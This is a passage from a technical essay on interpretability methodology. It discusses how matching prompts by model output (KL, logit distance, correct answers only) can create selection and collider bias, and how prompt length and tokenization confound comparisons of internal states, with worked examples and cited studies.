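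The pair with one altered rare token is about 40 times closer than P4 and P5 by KL, but about 200 times farther apart by log-probability distance. Even the pair with 1,000 altered tokens would pass a KL tolerance of 0.01. A large log-probability distance always requires the state to move by at least |c − c′| / σ_max.

A model can't usually change one token's logit alone, because its state has far fewer numbers than its vocabulary has tokens. But it can change the logits of many rare tokens together while the likely tokens keep their probabilities. If ten tokens have nearly all the probability, a small change in the state adds almost nothing to the KL as long as it shifts those ten logits equally. Shifting them equally puts nine conditions on the 768 numbers in GPT-2's state, so the state can move in at least 759 independent directions with little effect on the KL, until a rare token becomes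 likely.

*The Geometry of Language Model Logits* (2026) illustrates how little low-probability tokens affect a divergence. It keeps the 500 highest logits and replaces the rest, at least 99 per cent of the vocabulary, with a fitted two-parameter curve. Across four model families, the average Jensen-Shannon divergence from the original distribution is only 0.008.

### Results from comparing two models

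Research that compares two models on the same inputs also shows a gap between similar outputs and similar states. If two models give identical distributions for every input, their final states can still differ, but only by an invertible linear transformation, provided that their states and unembedding vectors span the whole space.

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that two models' states can be far from any linear relation even when the KL divergence between their outputs is arbitrarily small, as long as it is not zero. In their construction, both models choose the same top label for each input, but their unembedding vectors are arranged differently, so the runner-up labels differ. Lengthening these vectors gives the top label nearly all the probability, so the difference in runners-up adds very little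 to the KL.

In a simulation, as the length of the vectors increased from 3 to 18, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation between the two sets of states never rose above 0.001 (a perfect linear relation would give 1).

In *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) replace KL with the distance between centred logits, averaged over inputs. This is another form of the log-probability distance |c − c′|. They prove that if the averaged distance is small enough, the two models' states must be approximately linearly related.

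They tested the difference on image classifiers by training "student" networks to imitate a "teacher" that recognised 33 types of bird. A linear classifier could read attributes such as crest colour from the teacher's states with 92 per cent accuracy. This accuracy fell to 6 per cent for students trained to minimise KL, close to the chance level of 3 per cent, although these students recognised the birds slightly better than the teacher. It was 72 to 75 per cent for students trained to match logits.

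Both papers compare two models, not two prompts, so their theorems do not directly apply to output-matched pairs. Two prompts in one model share the same unembedding matrix, which rules out the rearrangement in the 2025 proof, and there is no change of coordinates to allow for. If the centred matrix has full rank, identical distributions mean identical normalised states, not just linearly related ones.

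The relation between KL and log-probability distance does carry over, because it holds for any two distributions. If no token has a probability below τ after either prompt, and τ is at most 1/3, the 2026 paper gives

2 KL(P ‖ Q) ≤ |c − c′|² ≤ (4 (ln τ)² / τ) · KL(P ‖ Q)

The left side guarantees a small KL when the log-probabilities match tightly. The right side gives only a very weak guarantee in the other direction. If τ is one in a million, a KL of 0.01 only ensures that the log-probability distance is below about 2,760. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the distance could not exceed about 3,090 anyway, because no log-probability could differ by more than 13.8.

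To guarantee a distance of 1 or less, the KL must be below about 0.000000001. That is almost a million times smaller than the BF16 noise that Yang, Tang and colleagues measured between two runs of the same model. A better proof would not help much, because the 2026 paper also shows that the dependence on τ is close to the best possible, even for the Jensen-Shannon divergence.

### Where a difference can be informative

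Comparing normalised final states is largely another way of comparing outputs. If a study matches prompts tightly on log-probabilities, their normalised final states will be similar by construction, except in directions that barely affect the output. This similarity is therefore not evidence of a shared mechanism.

If a study matches prompts only on the top token or on KL, a difference in the final states may reflect an output difference that the matching rule allows. Reporting the log-probability distance next to the KL would help readers judge how much the outputs still differ.

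Requiring a small log-probability distance isn't sensible for every pair. A prompt about Astrid Lindgren might make "Pippi" a thousand times more likely than a prompt about an invented Swede would, even though its probability is negligible in both cases. Few researchers would want to reject the pair for that. Nielsen and colleagues warn that logit distance can give weight to noise in unlikely labels.

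A compromise is to compare only tokens whose probability is above some minimum after at least one of the prompts. But a match on *n* tokens can fix at most *n* − 1 directions of the state. Matching the 20 tokens that accounted for most of the divergence in the study of film recommendations would fix at most 19 directions, while the state in models of that size typically has thousands of dimensions.

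Even a perfect output match leaves much more room for differences earlier in the network. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs, and an output match constrains the sum of their 156 contributions but not the individual ones.

The state at an earlier layer equals the final vector minus everything that later layers add, so the constraint is probably strongest just before the output and weaker further back. How much it weakens depends on the model, and no general theorem gives the amount. Nielsen and colleagues (2025) describe extending such results to earlier layers as an open problem, even for comparisons between models.

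An output match does not directly constrain earlier positions in the prompt, because they affect the prediction only when later positions attend to them. Whatever the last layer adds to those positions cannot affect the next-token prediction, because attention in that layer uses the states they had before it. A difference that exists only in those additions is irrelevant to how the model reached the prediction.

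An output match does not fix the middle-layer states at the subject's name, which mattered most for exact recall in the tests by Saynova and colleagues. If two prompts both lead to "Sweden" with nearly the same output distribution, those states are a better place to look for a difference than the states that directly produce the answer.

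## How selecting prompts by output can bias the comparison

Suppose a researcher matches two sets of prompts that lead the model to output "Sweden" and finds that its middle layers differ between the sets at the subject's name. The model might use a different mechanism for each set, or the difference might come from how the researcher chose the prompts. Matching usually means running the model on many candidate prompts and keeping those with suitable outputs, and the prompts that remain may be unusual.

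### The case for matching

A comparison can isolate a mechanism only if nothing else that affects the measurement differs between the prompts. Different outputs affect the measurement, because a model's late states must differ when its answers do. Prompts that engage different mechanisms also tend to have different outputs, since a model is often more confident when it recalls a fact than when it guesses. Unless the researcher matches the outputs, an internal difference could therefore reflect the mechanism, the output or both.

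Consciousness researchers have faced a similar problem. To find the brain activity that accompanies conscious seeing, they compare trials in which people report seeing a stimulus with trials in which they don't. But people are usually also better at identifying the stimuli they report seeing. Morales, Chiang and Lau (2015), in *Controlling for performance capacity confounds in neuroimaging studies of conscious awareness*, argue that a difference in brain activity may therefore show only that the brain processed one stimulus better, so researchers can't interpret it unless task performance is equal. Awareness corresponds to the mechanism here, task performance to the output, and brain activity to the model's internal states.

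Morales and colleagues admit that equal performance is hard to achieve. In 2006, Lau and Passingham showed people brief shapes, each followed by a second image that made the shape hard to see. They found two delays between the shape and the second image at which people identified the shapes equally well but differed in how often they reported seeing them. The difference was only about 10 per cent, and the method works for one kind of stimulus. Another study compared the healthy and damaged sides of a patient's visual field, but such patients are very rare, and the damaged side needed stronger stimuli. Even with equal performance, conscious seeing may lead to other brain activity, such as preparing a response.

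Keeping only the correct trials makes accuracy 100 per cent in both conditions, but the conditions can still differ in the strength of the brain's signal. Lamy, Salti and Bar-Haim used this method in 2009 to compare trials with and without awareness, in a task where people had to say which quarter of a display contained a target. They also tried to subtract the effect of lucky guesses, assuming that brain activity was the same on those trials as on wrong trials. Morales and colleagues simulated 10,000 trials of a similar task in which signal strength varied continuously and people reported seeing the stimulus when the signal was strong. The correction made little difference, because correct answers without awareness still came from weaker signals. Morales and colleagues propose a better correction, but it assumes that brain activity rises in proportion to signal strength, and they still prefer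 experiments designed to produce equal performance.

A later chapter by Morales, Odegaard and Maniscalco, *The Neural Substrates of Conscious Perception without Performance Confounds*, calls the shortcut "artificial" matching and advises against it. It also raises two problems that apply even to well-matched experiments. First, equal performance on one task doesn't guarantee equal performance on another. People may be equally good at telling two stimuli apart but not at noticing whether a stimulus is present, much as two prompts can match on the next token and lead to different text later. Second, awareness may help people do the task, in which case matching removes part of what the researchers want to study.

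A mechanism in a language model, by definition, produces the output, so a researcher who selects prompts by output is always selecting on a consequence of the mechanism under study.

### Selecting on a consequence

Statisticians call the resulting error post-treatment bias. It arises when researchers select cases by, or adjust for, something the treatment can affect. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres explain it with an imaginary civics class in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* (2018). A school randomly assigns some students to the class, and researchers later check who votes. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so a difference in turnout is evidence that the class had an effect.

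Now suppose the researchers look only at students who have little interest in politics after the class. If the class raises interest, students who took it and still have little interest are probably the hardest to engage, and in this example they tend to come from poorer families. The uninterested students who did not take it include many whom the class would have won over. If *τ* is the class's true effect on voting, *u* is family background and *γ* is the effect of background on voting, the comparison gives

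observed difference = τ + γ ( E[u | class, low interest] − E[u | no class, low interest] )

where *E* is an average. Without the selection, the two averages would be equal in expectation and the last term would disappear. With it, the class can seem to lower turnout even if it has no effect on voting.

Montgomery and colleagues also ran a real experiment, in which 1,234 participants read a short biography of a Colorado judge. A randomly chosen group was also told that Donald Trump had named her as a possible Supreme Court nominee. This information lowered support for keeping her in office by 0.21 points on a four-point scale. But among participants who saw their own politics as close to hers, it appeared to raise support by 0.26 points. This happened because Trump's endorsement made the judge seem more conservative, so the people who felt close to her were more conservative in the treated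 group than in the control group. The researchers found selection or adjustment of this kind in 35 of 75 experimental studies from three leading political science journals.

In a comparison of recall with guessing, the treatment is whether the prompt names a real or an invented person, and the output comes after the treatment. The model may predict "Sweden" for a famous Swede whose name sounds only slightly Swedish, because it recalls the fact. For an invented person, the model can use only the name, so only very Swedish names pass the filter. The names in the two matched sets will then differ in how Swedish they sound, even if the names in the full candidate sets were equally Swedish.

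Stricter matching can make this worse. Suppose, in a toy model, that the log-odds of "Sweden" equal the strength of the name cue, plus 3 if the model recalls the fact. For both prompts to reach log-odds of 4, the real name needs a cue of 1 and the invented name a cue of 4. Matching the probabilities exactly therefore makes the name cues differ by 3, the same amount that recall adds. The researcher might then find a large difference in components that respond to names and mistake it for part of recall.

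### Two routes to the right answer

Selection can even create a link between two unrelated mechanisms. A variable that two causes both affect is called a collider, because their arrows meet at it in a causal diagram. *Inferring Causal Relationships Between Risk Factors and Outcomes* gives the example of an ear, nose and throat clinic. Even if ear and throat infections are independent in the population, a patient at the clinic who has no ear infection probably has a throat infection, because the patient must have some reason for the visit.

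A correct answer can work in the same way as a visit to the clinic. Suppose that recall is available on half of all prompts and a name heuristic is available on half, independently, and that either is enough for the right answer. Of 400 prompts, 100 fall into each group:

| Routes available | Prompts | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Recall and heuristic | 100 | 100 |
| Recall only | 100 | 100 |
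| Heuristic only | 100 | 100 |
| Neither | 100 | 0 |

Across all 400 prompts, the heuristic is available for half of those with recall and half of those without recall. Among the 300 prompts answered correctly, it is available for half of the 200 with recall but all of the 100 without recall. Selecting only correct answers therefore changes the correlation between the two routes from 0 to −0.5.

Among correct answers, the heuristic's components are active twice as often without recall as with it. Neither route influences the other in this example, so a researcher would be wrong to conclude from this difference that the model turns the heuristic off when it can recall the fact. Lucky guesses weaken the effect without removing it. If the model also got 25 of the "neither" prompts right by chance, the heuristic would be available in 80 per cent of the correct answers without recall.

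Munafò, Tilling and colleagues (2017) point out in *Collider scope* that people often accept that selection makes a sample less representative but assume it has little effect on the associations within the sample. The association in the 400 prompts exists only because of the selection.

*Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* contrasts a collider with a confounder, which causes bias if researchers do not adjust for it. Output matching treats the output as a confounder, although it strictly can't be one, because the model computes it after the internal states that the researcher compares. The bias in an unmatched comparison comes from whatever in the prompts makes the answers differ, such as the country of the person each prompt names.

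### Matches that are partly luck

Selection causes a further problem when the output is a noisy measure of what the researcher cares about. In *Regressive research*, Shanks (2016) criticises psychologists who look for unconscious processing by selecting people who score zero or less on an awareness test. He simulated 200 people whose awareness score and task performance both depended on one underlying variable, so unconscious processing was impossible. Those with awareness scores of zero or less still averaged 64 on the task, where chance was 0 and the average for everyone was 101. Most of them had some awareness, but random error had pushed their scores down.

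A next-token distribution has little random error of this kind, because the same prompt gives nearly the same result each time. The problem arises when a researcher uses the output for one wording to estimate the model's general confidence in a fact. Suppose the top token has an average probability of 0.9 for recall prompts and 0.4 for heuristic prompts, and the researcher pairs a recall prompt with a heuristic prompt because both give 0.7. If the correlation between wordings is 0.5 within each group, and the averages and spreads stay the same, the expected probability under a new wording is 0.80 for the recall prompt and 0.55 for the heuristic prompt. The researcher could detect this by checking each match on a wording that wasn't used to select it.

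### Keeping only correct answers

Some researchers test whether the working a model writes before its answer reflects the computation behind that answer, using only questions the model gets right. Pan and Pan (2026) measured how much this filter changes the result in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*. They also reviewed 18 papers and found one analysis that keeps only questions where the model gives the same answer with and without written working, which is close to a top-token match.

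Their causal model has seven variables: task difficulty, whether the model has a shortcut to the answer, whether it relies on its written working, whether the working is correct, whether the answer is correct, whether the researcher changes a step, and whether the answer then changes as it should. Filtering for correct answers can bias the result in two ways. The first is difficulty confounding: difficulty can lower both accuracy and the rate of appropriate changes, so the filter selects easier tasks, on which the model looks more faithful. The second is that reliance on the working and the shortcut can both lead to a correct answer, which makes correctness a collider, as in the example with recall and the name heuristic.

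Four models attempted arithmetic tasks with several steps, then a second version of each task with one intermediate value changed. The table shows the percentage of changed versions that the models answered correctly, for all tasks and for those where the model answered the original version correctly.

| Model | Tasks | Accuracy on original | All tasks | Correct originals only | Gap (95 per cent interval) |
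|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 100 | 79.0 | 44.0 | 45.6 | 1.6 (−3.4 to 6.6) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 200 | 66.5 | 55.5 | 57.9 | 2.4 (−2.6 to 7.2) |
| GLM-5.3 | 1,000 | 51.5 | 50.7 | 58.1 | 7.4 (4.3 to 10.4) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 300 | 48.3 | 52.7 | 58.6 | 6.0 (0.2 to 11.8) |

The evidence for a positive gap is clear for GLM-5.3, borderline for DeepSeek V4 Flash and inconclusive for the other two models. A positive gap is not very surprising, because the changed version is also an arithmetic problem, and a model that solves one version is more likely to solve the other. So the results are better evidence about filtering than about faithfulness.

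To see how much difficulty might explain, Pan and Pan grouped the tasks by how many steps they could change. Differences between these groups accounted for 42.8 per cent of the GLM-5.3 gap. When they grouped the same tasks by how far the change moved the right answer, the share was 26.6 per cent. Both groupings leave most of the gap unexplained, and because the share depends on the grouping, neither figure measures the causal effect of difficulty.

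The experiment did not really test the collider path. The tasks included a suggested answer that the model could copy, but the researchers detected no copying under neutral wording. Their detector would miss a model that silently copied a correct suggestion, and 72 per cent of the suggestions were correct. In a separate small test, they told DeepSeek V4 Pro to rely on the suggestion, and it copied a wrong one in all 12 cases. A filter on correct answers would remove all 12 but keep the five cases in which GLM-5.3 copied a correct suggestion under pressure. A study that keeps only correct answers can therefore make a shortcut look more reliable than it is.

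### What carries over to internal comparisons

The 7.4 points don't carry over, because the size of the gap depends on the model, the task and the measure. The formula behind it does. Pan and Pan show that the gap equals the covariance between the outcome and correctness, divided by the share of correct answers. The same algebra works for any internal measurement *M* and any matching rule. If *K* is 1 for prompts that the rule keeps and 0 for the others, *k* is the share it keeps, and *r* is the correlation between *M* and *K*, then

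average M of kept prompts − average M of all prompts = Cov(M, K) / k = r · SD(M) · √((1 − k) / k)

If the rule keeps 90 per cent of the prompts, the square root is about 0.33, and a weak correlation of 0.1 would shift the average by 0.03 standard deviations. If it keeps 10 per cent, the square root is 3, and the same correlation would shift the average by 0.3 standard deviations. Melamed and colleagues kept between 44 and 96 per cent of their optimized prompts, depending on the model, so the square root ranges from 1.1 to 0.2. For the same correlation, selection could shift the average about 5.5 times as far in one model as in another.

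When a study compares two conditions, the bias from selection is the difference between the shifts it causes in each condition, so equal shifts cancel out. Discarding the same share of prompts from each condition does not guarantee equal shifts. Montgomery and colleagues point out that different kinds of people may fail an attention check in two groups even if the failure rates are the same. Similarly, different kinds of prompts could fail a matching rule in each condition.

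Pan and Pan recommend using all cases whenever the outcome is measurable for all of them. Researchers can measure a model's internal states on every prompt, so they could always follow this advice. But using every prompt would bring back the output differences that matching was meant to remove.

### Replies to the objection

Limiting the claim to matched prompts removes the worry that they are unrepresentative, but a causal claim about those prompts can still be false. In the 400-prompt example, correct answers with recall have less heuristic activity than correct answers without it, but recall doesn't reduce heuristic activity, even for the correct answers.

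A study should report how many prompts were discarded in each condition and how they differ from the kept prompts, to help readers see whether selection has made the two sets different. In the made-up report below, the name cue is the probability the model gives to "Sweden" when a prompt asks only where the name is common. PRISM also used this check.

| | Real people | Invented people |
|---|---|---|
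| Candidate prompts | 500 | 500 |
| Prompts kept | 300 | 60 |
| Average name cue, all candidates | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Average name cue, prompts kept | 0.45 | 0.80 |

Here, selection has clearly favoured very Swedish names among the invented people. The researcher could also match on the name cue, but matching only fixes imbalances that someone thought to measure. Statistical adjustment has the same limit. Pan and Pan reweighted the correct answers by the number of steps that they could change, and this removed only 23 to 34 per cent of the GLM-5.3 gap.

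A study can also report its result at several tolerances and without any selection. The unselected comparison has no selection bias, but the outputs differ. The strictest match removes most of that difference and introduces a risk of selection bias. If the internal difference is about the same in both, neither output differences nor selection bias can easily explain it alone. If it appears only at the strictest tolerance, where the study discards the most prompts, selection is a likely cause. A change of sign, as in the judge experiment, is also a warning.

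The researcher should choose the tolerances before seeing the internal results, as with the limit for an equivalence test. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) similarly warns that choosing a layer because a trial intervention had a large effect there biases the test that follows.

The best way to avoid this bias is to build pairs whose answer is fixed by design, because this holds a cause of the answer constant and makes selection unnecessary. In the "lazy dog" test by Nikolaou and colleagues, for example, every prompt led to the same next token, so there were no mismatches to discard. If the model sometimes gives a different answer, dropping those cases reintroduces the bias, though a few failures do little harm. Pan and Pan, for example, found no gap on a set of logic tasks where GLM-5.3 answered 99.5 per cent correctly.

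However, prompts with such reliable answers tend to be easy, and many interesting comparisons can't use them. For example, an invented person has no true birthplace, so no design can guarantee that the model will answer "Sweden". The researcher could adjust the invented name until the probabilities agree, but that creates the same imbalance as selecting prompts whose probabilities agree, with a name cue of 4 in one prompt and 1 in the other. Morales and colleagues suspect that matching performance always creates a difference somewhere else.

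When comparing recall with guessing, a reasonable compromise is to choose real and invented people with equally Swedish names before running the model, and to keep every prompt. The model will probably be more confident about the real people. The study can report this comparison next to the output-matched one, so readers can see whether the internal difference depends on the name cue, on confidence or on neither.

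## Differences caused by prompt length and tokenization

The names of a real person and an invented one may have different numbers of tokens, even if both names are equally Swedish. Vocabularies tend to contain common names whole, while an invented name usually splits into several tokens. The prompt about the invented person is then longer, its later words are at different positions, and the model has more tokens to combine. Any of these differences can change an internal measurement, even if the output and the mechanism stay the same.

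### How length changes the measurements

A transformer encodes the position of each token to represent word order. GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each token's vector, so the word "born" has a different initial vector at position 5 than at position 6. Most newer models use rotary encoding, which rotates each vector used in the attention comparison by an angle set by its position. Attention between two tokens then depends partly on how far apart they are.

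A model's activations can also reveal how many tokens it has processed. In *Length Representations in Large Language Models*, Moon, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked models to shorten sentences, then trained a small neural network on the models' activations to predict how many tokens had been written so far. Predictions from the attention output of Llama-2-7B's second layer explained up to 99 per cent of the variance. The study counted tokens in the answer, not the prompt, but a probe could probably use similar information to tell long prompts from short ones.

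Length also affects attention weights. The weights at each position add up to 1, so a longer prompt leaves less for each token on average. Yang and Song (2026), in *Before Attention Sinks Form*, calculate how much attention the first token would get if every position spread its attention evenly over itself and all earlier tokens. For a text of *T* tokens, averaged over positions from the 17th onwards, this is

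baseline = (1/17 + 1/18 + … + 1/T) / (T − 16)

A head with perfectly even attention would, on average, give the first token 2.8 per cent of its attention in a 64-token text, 1.1 per cent in a 256-token text and 0.4 per cent in a 1,024-token text. Length alone therefore makes the figure seven times as high in the shortest text as in the longest. Dividing the measured attention by this baseline removes the effect.

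Many attention heads put much of their weight on the first token even when it is irrelevant to the prediction. Researchers call this an attention sink. Yang and Song say that a sink forms at the first layer where at least half the heads give the first token more than 30 per cent of their attention, on average. To test whether this layer depends on text length, they cut the same 30 texts to 64, 256 and 1,024 tokens and ran them through Qwen3. At 64 tokens, the sink formed at layer 7 for 28 texts and at layer 3 for the other two. At both longer lengths, it formed at layer 7 for all 30.

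Length therefore made no difference to the typical text, and two exceptions out of 30 are weak evidence that short prompts vary more. A larger test at 256 tokens fits the pattern, with sinks forming at layer 7 in 499 of 500 texts. In GLM-Z1, however, sinks formed anywhere from layer 6 to layer 16 on the same 500 texts, so the layer can still vary a lot between prompts of equal length. Cutting a text also changes its ending, and therefore the next token. To measure the effect of length on output-matched pairs, a study would have to add or remove text earlier in the prompt and check that the prediction stays the same.

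Averages over positions are especially sensitive to length because some tokens have extremely large activations. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports that a single direction accounted for 70 to 99.9 per cent of the variance in the middle layers of ten models. In Llama-3.1-8B, most of that variance came from the first token.

Suppose the first token has a value of 1,000 along this direction and all others have 0. The average is 100 for a 10-token prompt and 25 for a 40-token prompt. If the rest of the average is the same vector of norm 50 in both prompts, at right angles to this direction, the difference in prompt length alone produces a cosine distance of 0.2 between the two averages.

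Leaving out the first position reduced the direction's share of the variance from 97 to 3 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share was still 99.7 per cent in Qwen-2.5-7B. For models like Qwen, a researcher can remove the direction from every state or discard tokens with unusually long vectors. Delisle and Tan tried discarding tokens on a set of published Qwen features. A cutoff of 5, 10 or 20 times the median length removed about 0.8 per cent of tokens and nearly eliminated the distortion. The direction's share also varies with depth. In Pythia-1.4B, it was 93 to 94 per cent at layers 3 and 12 but 11 per cent at the final layer. The middle layers, where an output match leaves more room for a difference in mechanism, therefore need the most care.

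Counting features instead of averaging has the same problem, because longer prompts tend to activate more features. If a 10-token prompt activates 200 features and a 40-token prompt activates 500, the share of these features active on both can't exceed 200/500, or 0.4, even if the longer prompt activates every feature that the shorter one does.

### Which positions to compare

When two prompts have different lengths, it is not obvious which positions correspond. Here is a made-up split of two prompts:

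| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real person | Ast | rid | Lind | gren | was | born | in | |
| Invented person | Or | vil | Sven | q | vist | was | born | in |

Position 4 holds the last token of one name but a middle token of the other. PRISM's results suggest that a model recalling a fact depends heavily on the state at the subject's last token, so patching at position 4 could fail simply because it copies the wrong part of the name. Counting positions from the end would line up these two prompts, but not a pair in which one ends with "was born in" and the other with "comes from the country of".

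The simplest remedy is to compare only the last position. *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026) does this for passages of 15 tokens and passages of 500 to 600 tokens, all ending in a full stop. Because the final token is the same in every passage, its identity cannot separate the groups, but its position and the amount of text before it still differ. Matching outputs also constrains the state most at the last position, at least in late layers, so comparing only that position could miss a difference in how the model processes the name.

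Researchers can also match positions by role, such as the last token of each name. This works for prompts of any length if the roles are clear. However, the model may need more layers to process a longer name. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) found that assembling a word from three tokens took about three more layers than assembling one from two, and each further token added less than one layer. At a given layer, the model may therefore have assembled a short name but not a long one. The researcher could compare each layer with several nearby layers of the other run, but making more comparisons raises the probability of a chance match.

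Padding makes two prompts equally long by adding tokens to the shorter one. Software often adds special padding tokens so that it can process several prompts together, and normally blocks attention to them. Delisle and Tan, for instance, pad on the right and exclude those positions from their measurements. This equalises the length of the stored data, but the words keep their original positions and the model still processes fewer real tokens for the shorter prompt. Ordinary filler words do increase the number of real tokens, but they have content of their own and can change the prediction. Filler at the start also replaces the first token, which often receives much of the attention.

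Replacing words with others that have the same number of tokens keeps the positions aligned without adding anything, but token count is related to how common a word is. To match a five-token invented name, a researcher may have to choose a real person with an unusual name, whom the model may know less well. The match also has to be checked for each model, because a pair that matches in one may not match in another. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) compared ten tokenizers on text from eight domains and found that the number of tokens for a given amount of text varied considerably with both the tokenizer and the domain, so equal word counts don't guarantee equal token counts.

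### An equal-length design with a control

Delisle and Tan use equal-length replacement in a test of subject–verb agreement. They built 32,000 prompts from ten sentence templates, 40 subject words and 20 distractor words, with each word in the singular and the plural. They kept only examples with equal token length and corresponding words at the same positions. These prompts, made up for illustration, have the same structure:

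| Version | Prompt | Expected verb |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The key near the cabinet | is |
| Changed subject | The keys near the cabinet | are |
| Changed distractor | The key near the cabinets | is |

They copied the activations of five chosen features into the original prompt's run, first from the version with a changed subject and then from the one with a changed distractor. An edit succeeded if copying from the changed subject switched the model's preference between "is" and "are" and copying from the changed distractor did not. In most models they could copy activations at every token, because each position had a clear counterpart in the other prompt.

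The distractor control rules out an edit that flips the verb after any change to the sentence. It also gives a reference for internal distance, because both changed versions contain a plural noun but only one requires a new verb. The edits rarely failed on the control. For example, the distractor edit left the preferred verb unchanged in at least 98 per cent of Qwen-2.5-7B's test prompts. The main edit was much less reliable, with success rates of about 64 per cent in Gemma-2-2B and 0 to 4 per cent in Qwen, depending on the feature-selection method.

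The original prompt and the distractor version are nearly an output-matched pair, since the same verb is correct in both. But Delisle and Tan compare only the logits of "is" and "are", so a study of matched outputs would also need one of the earlier matching rules.

The same design could work for the Lindgren example if the real and invented names had the same number of tokens. A second real Swede whose name has that many tokens could serve as the control, because changing the name would not change the answer or, presumably, the mechanism. The design excludes comparisons between prompts with different structures, such as a short question and a long one, or a sentence and its translation. It also excludes words whose singular and plural have different numbers of tokens. The result therefore applies to a narrow set of sentences and may not hold for ordinary text.

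### One word split two ways

Prompts with the same number of tokens can still differ in where the tokenizer splits the text. A vocabulary often contains both a single token for a word and shorter tokens that spell it. Busigin and Pinter fed Llama 2 7B the word "advanced" as one token, as "ad" + "vanced", and as "advance" + "d". Splitting it as "ad" + "vanced" gave almost the same next-token distribution as the single token, with a KL divergence of 0.05 and likely continuations such as "technology". After "advance" + "d", the model predicted "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" had begun a new word such as "draft" or "diet".

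The single token "advanced" and the split version "ad" + "vanced" form an output-matched pair under a tolerance of, for example, 0.1. The text is the same, but the model needs some extra processing for the split version. Busigin and Pinter located this processing by taking activations at the last piece of one split word and patching them into the last piece of another. They then measured how far the model's late-layer state at that position moved towards its usual state for the source word.

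When two words shared their last piece, as in "po" + "or" and "err" + "or", patching the second layer's attention output closed 53 per cent of the gap. When they shared their first piece, as in "fo" + "lder" and "fo" + "od", patching attention closed only 1 per cent, while patching the MLP closed 53 per cent. Attention therefore seems to bring over information from the earlier piece, and the MLP combines it with the last one. Attention does this mostly for split words. On a measure that suits both cases, patching attention closed 50.8 per cent of the gap for split words and 6.2 per cent for ordinary phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat".

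Across twelve models, the tokens of a split word were combined in the first 6 to 30 per cent of layers. If a model's processing of two prompts differs only in those layers, the difference may therefore reflect only how the tokenizer split the words.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, found a similar process in three models given text with one token per character. They compared each internal state with the model's input vectors for whole tokens and checked whether the original tokens were among the five closest matches at any position. At the best layer, this recovered between 51 and 97 per cent of the original tokens, depending on the model and benchmark. Removing the recovered words from the states reduced accuracy substantially when it began in early layers, but had little effect when it began in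 late ones. The models therefore appear to rebuild the words, then use them much like ordinary tokens.

### The same text as a control

A researcher can use a non-standard split to estimate how much of an internal difference comes from tokenization. Suppose the name in the Lindgren prompt has four tokens and the invented name has five. The researcher can run the Lindgren prompt normally, then again with one token of the name split in two, which gives the name five tokens without changing the text. If the model's internal activity differs as much between these two runs as it does between the Lindgren prompt and the invented-name prompt, tokenization alone could explain the difference between the two prompts.

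This control may overstate the effect, because models see few non-standard splits in training. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Broken Tokens?* that models understand such text but seem to treat it as misspelled. Models without instruction training imitated the supposed errors and produced nonsense, while instruction-trained models answered fluently in normal tokens. An instruction-trained model is therefore better for this control, because it is more likely to give the same answer to both versions.

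Zheng and colleagues tested three instruction-trained models on 20 benchmarks. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) reports similar tests on six tasks in 27 languages. The table gives the average performance loss as a percentage of performance with the normal split.

| Tests | Model | Random split | One token per character |
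|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-7B | 6.6 | 9.2 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 12.3 | 20.6 |
| | OLMo-2-7B | 26.9 | 38.0 |
| Ghosh and Jyothi | Qwen3-8B | 11.4 | 16.1 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 23.8 | 41.0 |
| | Gemma-3-12B | 9.9 | 20.9 |

Llama's loss is about twice as large in the second set of tests, but the two sets differ in tasks as well as languages. A split that barely affects an English prompt may therefore be a poor control in Thai or Basque.

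Ghosh and Jyothi also separated the effect of length from the effect of how the text is split into tokens. They repeated one benchmark using only non-standard splits with 95 to 105 per cent as many tokens as the standard one. Most of the performance loss remained across languages, so equal token counts do not make two prompts equivalent for the model.

These results compare accuracy without matching outputs. If accuracy falls from 80 to 75 per cent, the model may have changed its answer on 5 prompts in 100, or it may have lost 10 right answers and gained 5. Busigin and Pinter come closer to a matched comparison by checking individual words. Among the fifth of split words whose late state was most similar to that of the single token, the most likely next token was the same in 78 per cent of cases, compared with 24 per cent in the least similar fifth. Part of this link follows from the method,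 because they measured similarity close to the output. Splitting a word can leave the most likely next token unchanged, but researchers have to check this for every prompt.

In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the internal states that a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters produced for common words and for 50 random splits of each word into tokens. Fine-tuning the model on randomly split text brought these states closer together, especially in deeper layers, but fine-tuning it on normally split text did not. After fine-tuning on normally split text, random splits lowered the model's accuracy on a word-puzzle task by 29.8 points. Some versions of fine-tuning on randomly split text removed this loss entirely. Smaller distances were therefore associated with more stable answers, but Steger and colleagues did not test whether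 distances stay large when the outputs match.

A researcher could fill this gap by computing the KL divergence between the model's outputs on the normal and split versions of each prompt, then measuring internal distance only for pairs within the tolerance. Selection is less of a problem here than when comparing real and invented people, because the researcher keeps or drops both versions of a prompt together, so the two sets always contain the same text. The remaining prompts may still be unusually easy.

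Some tasks are unsuitable for this control because the token split changes their difficulty. Llama 3.1 normally groups the digits of a long number in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes "100", "000" and "0". When Zheng and colleagues grouped the digits from the right instead, the model's accuracy on ten-digit addition and subtraction rose from 36.5 to 70.2 per cent. A model might well use a different method when the digits line up. Very fine splits can also cause trouble if some layers attend only to a fixed number of recent tokens. *Effective Context in Transformers* (2026) points out that a fixed window covers different amounts of text under different encodings, so part of the prompt may fall outside it.

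### When answers split differently

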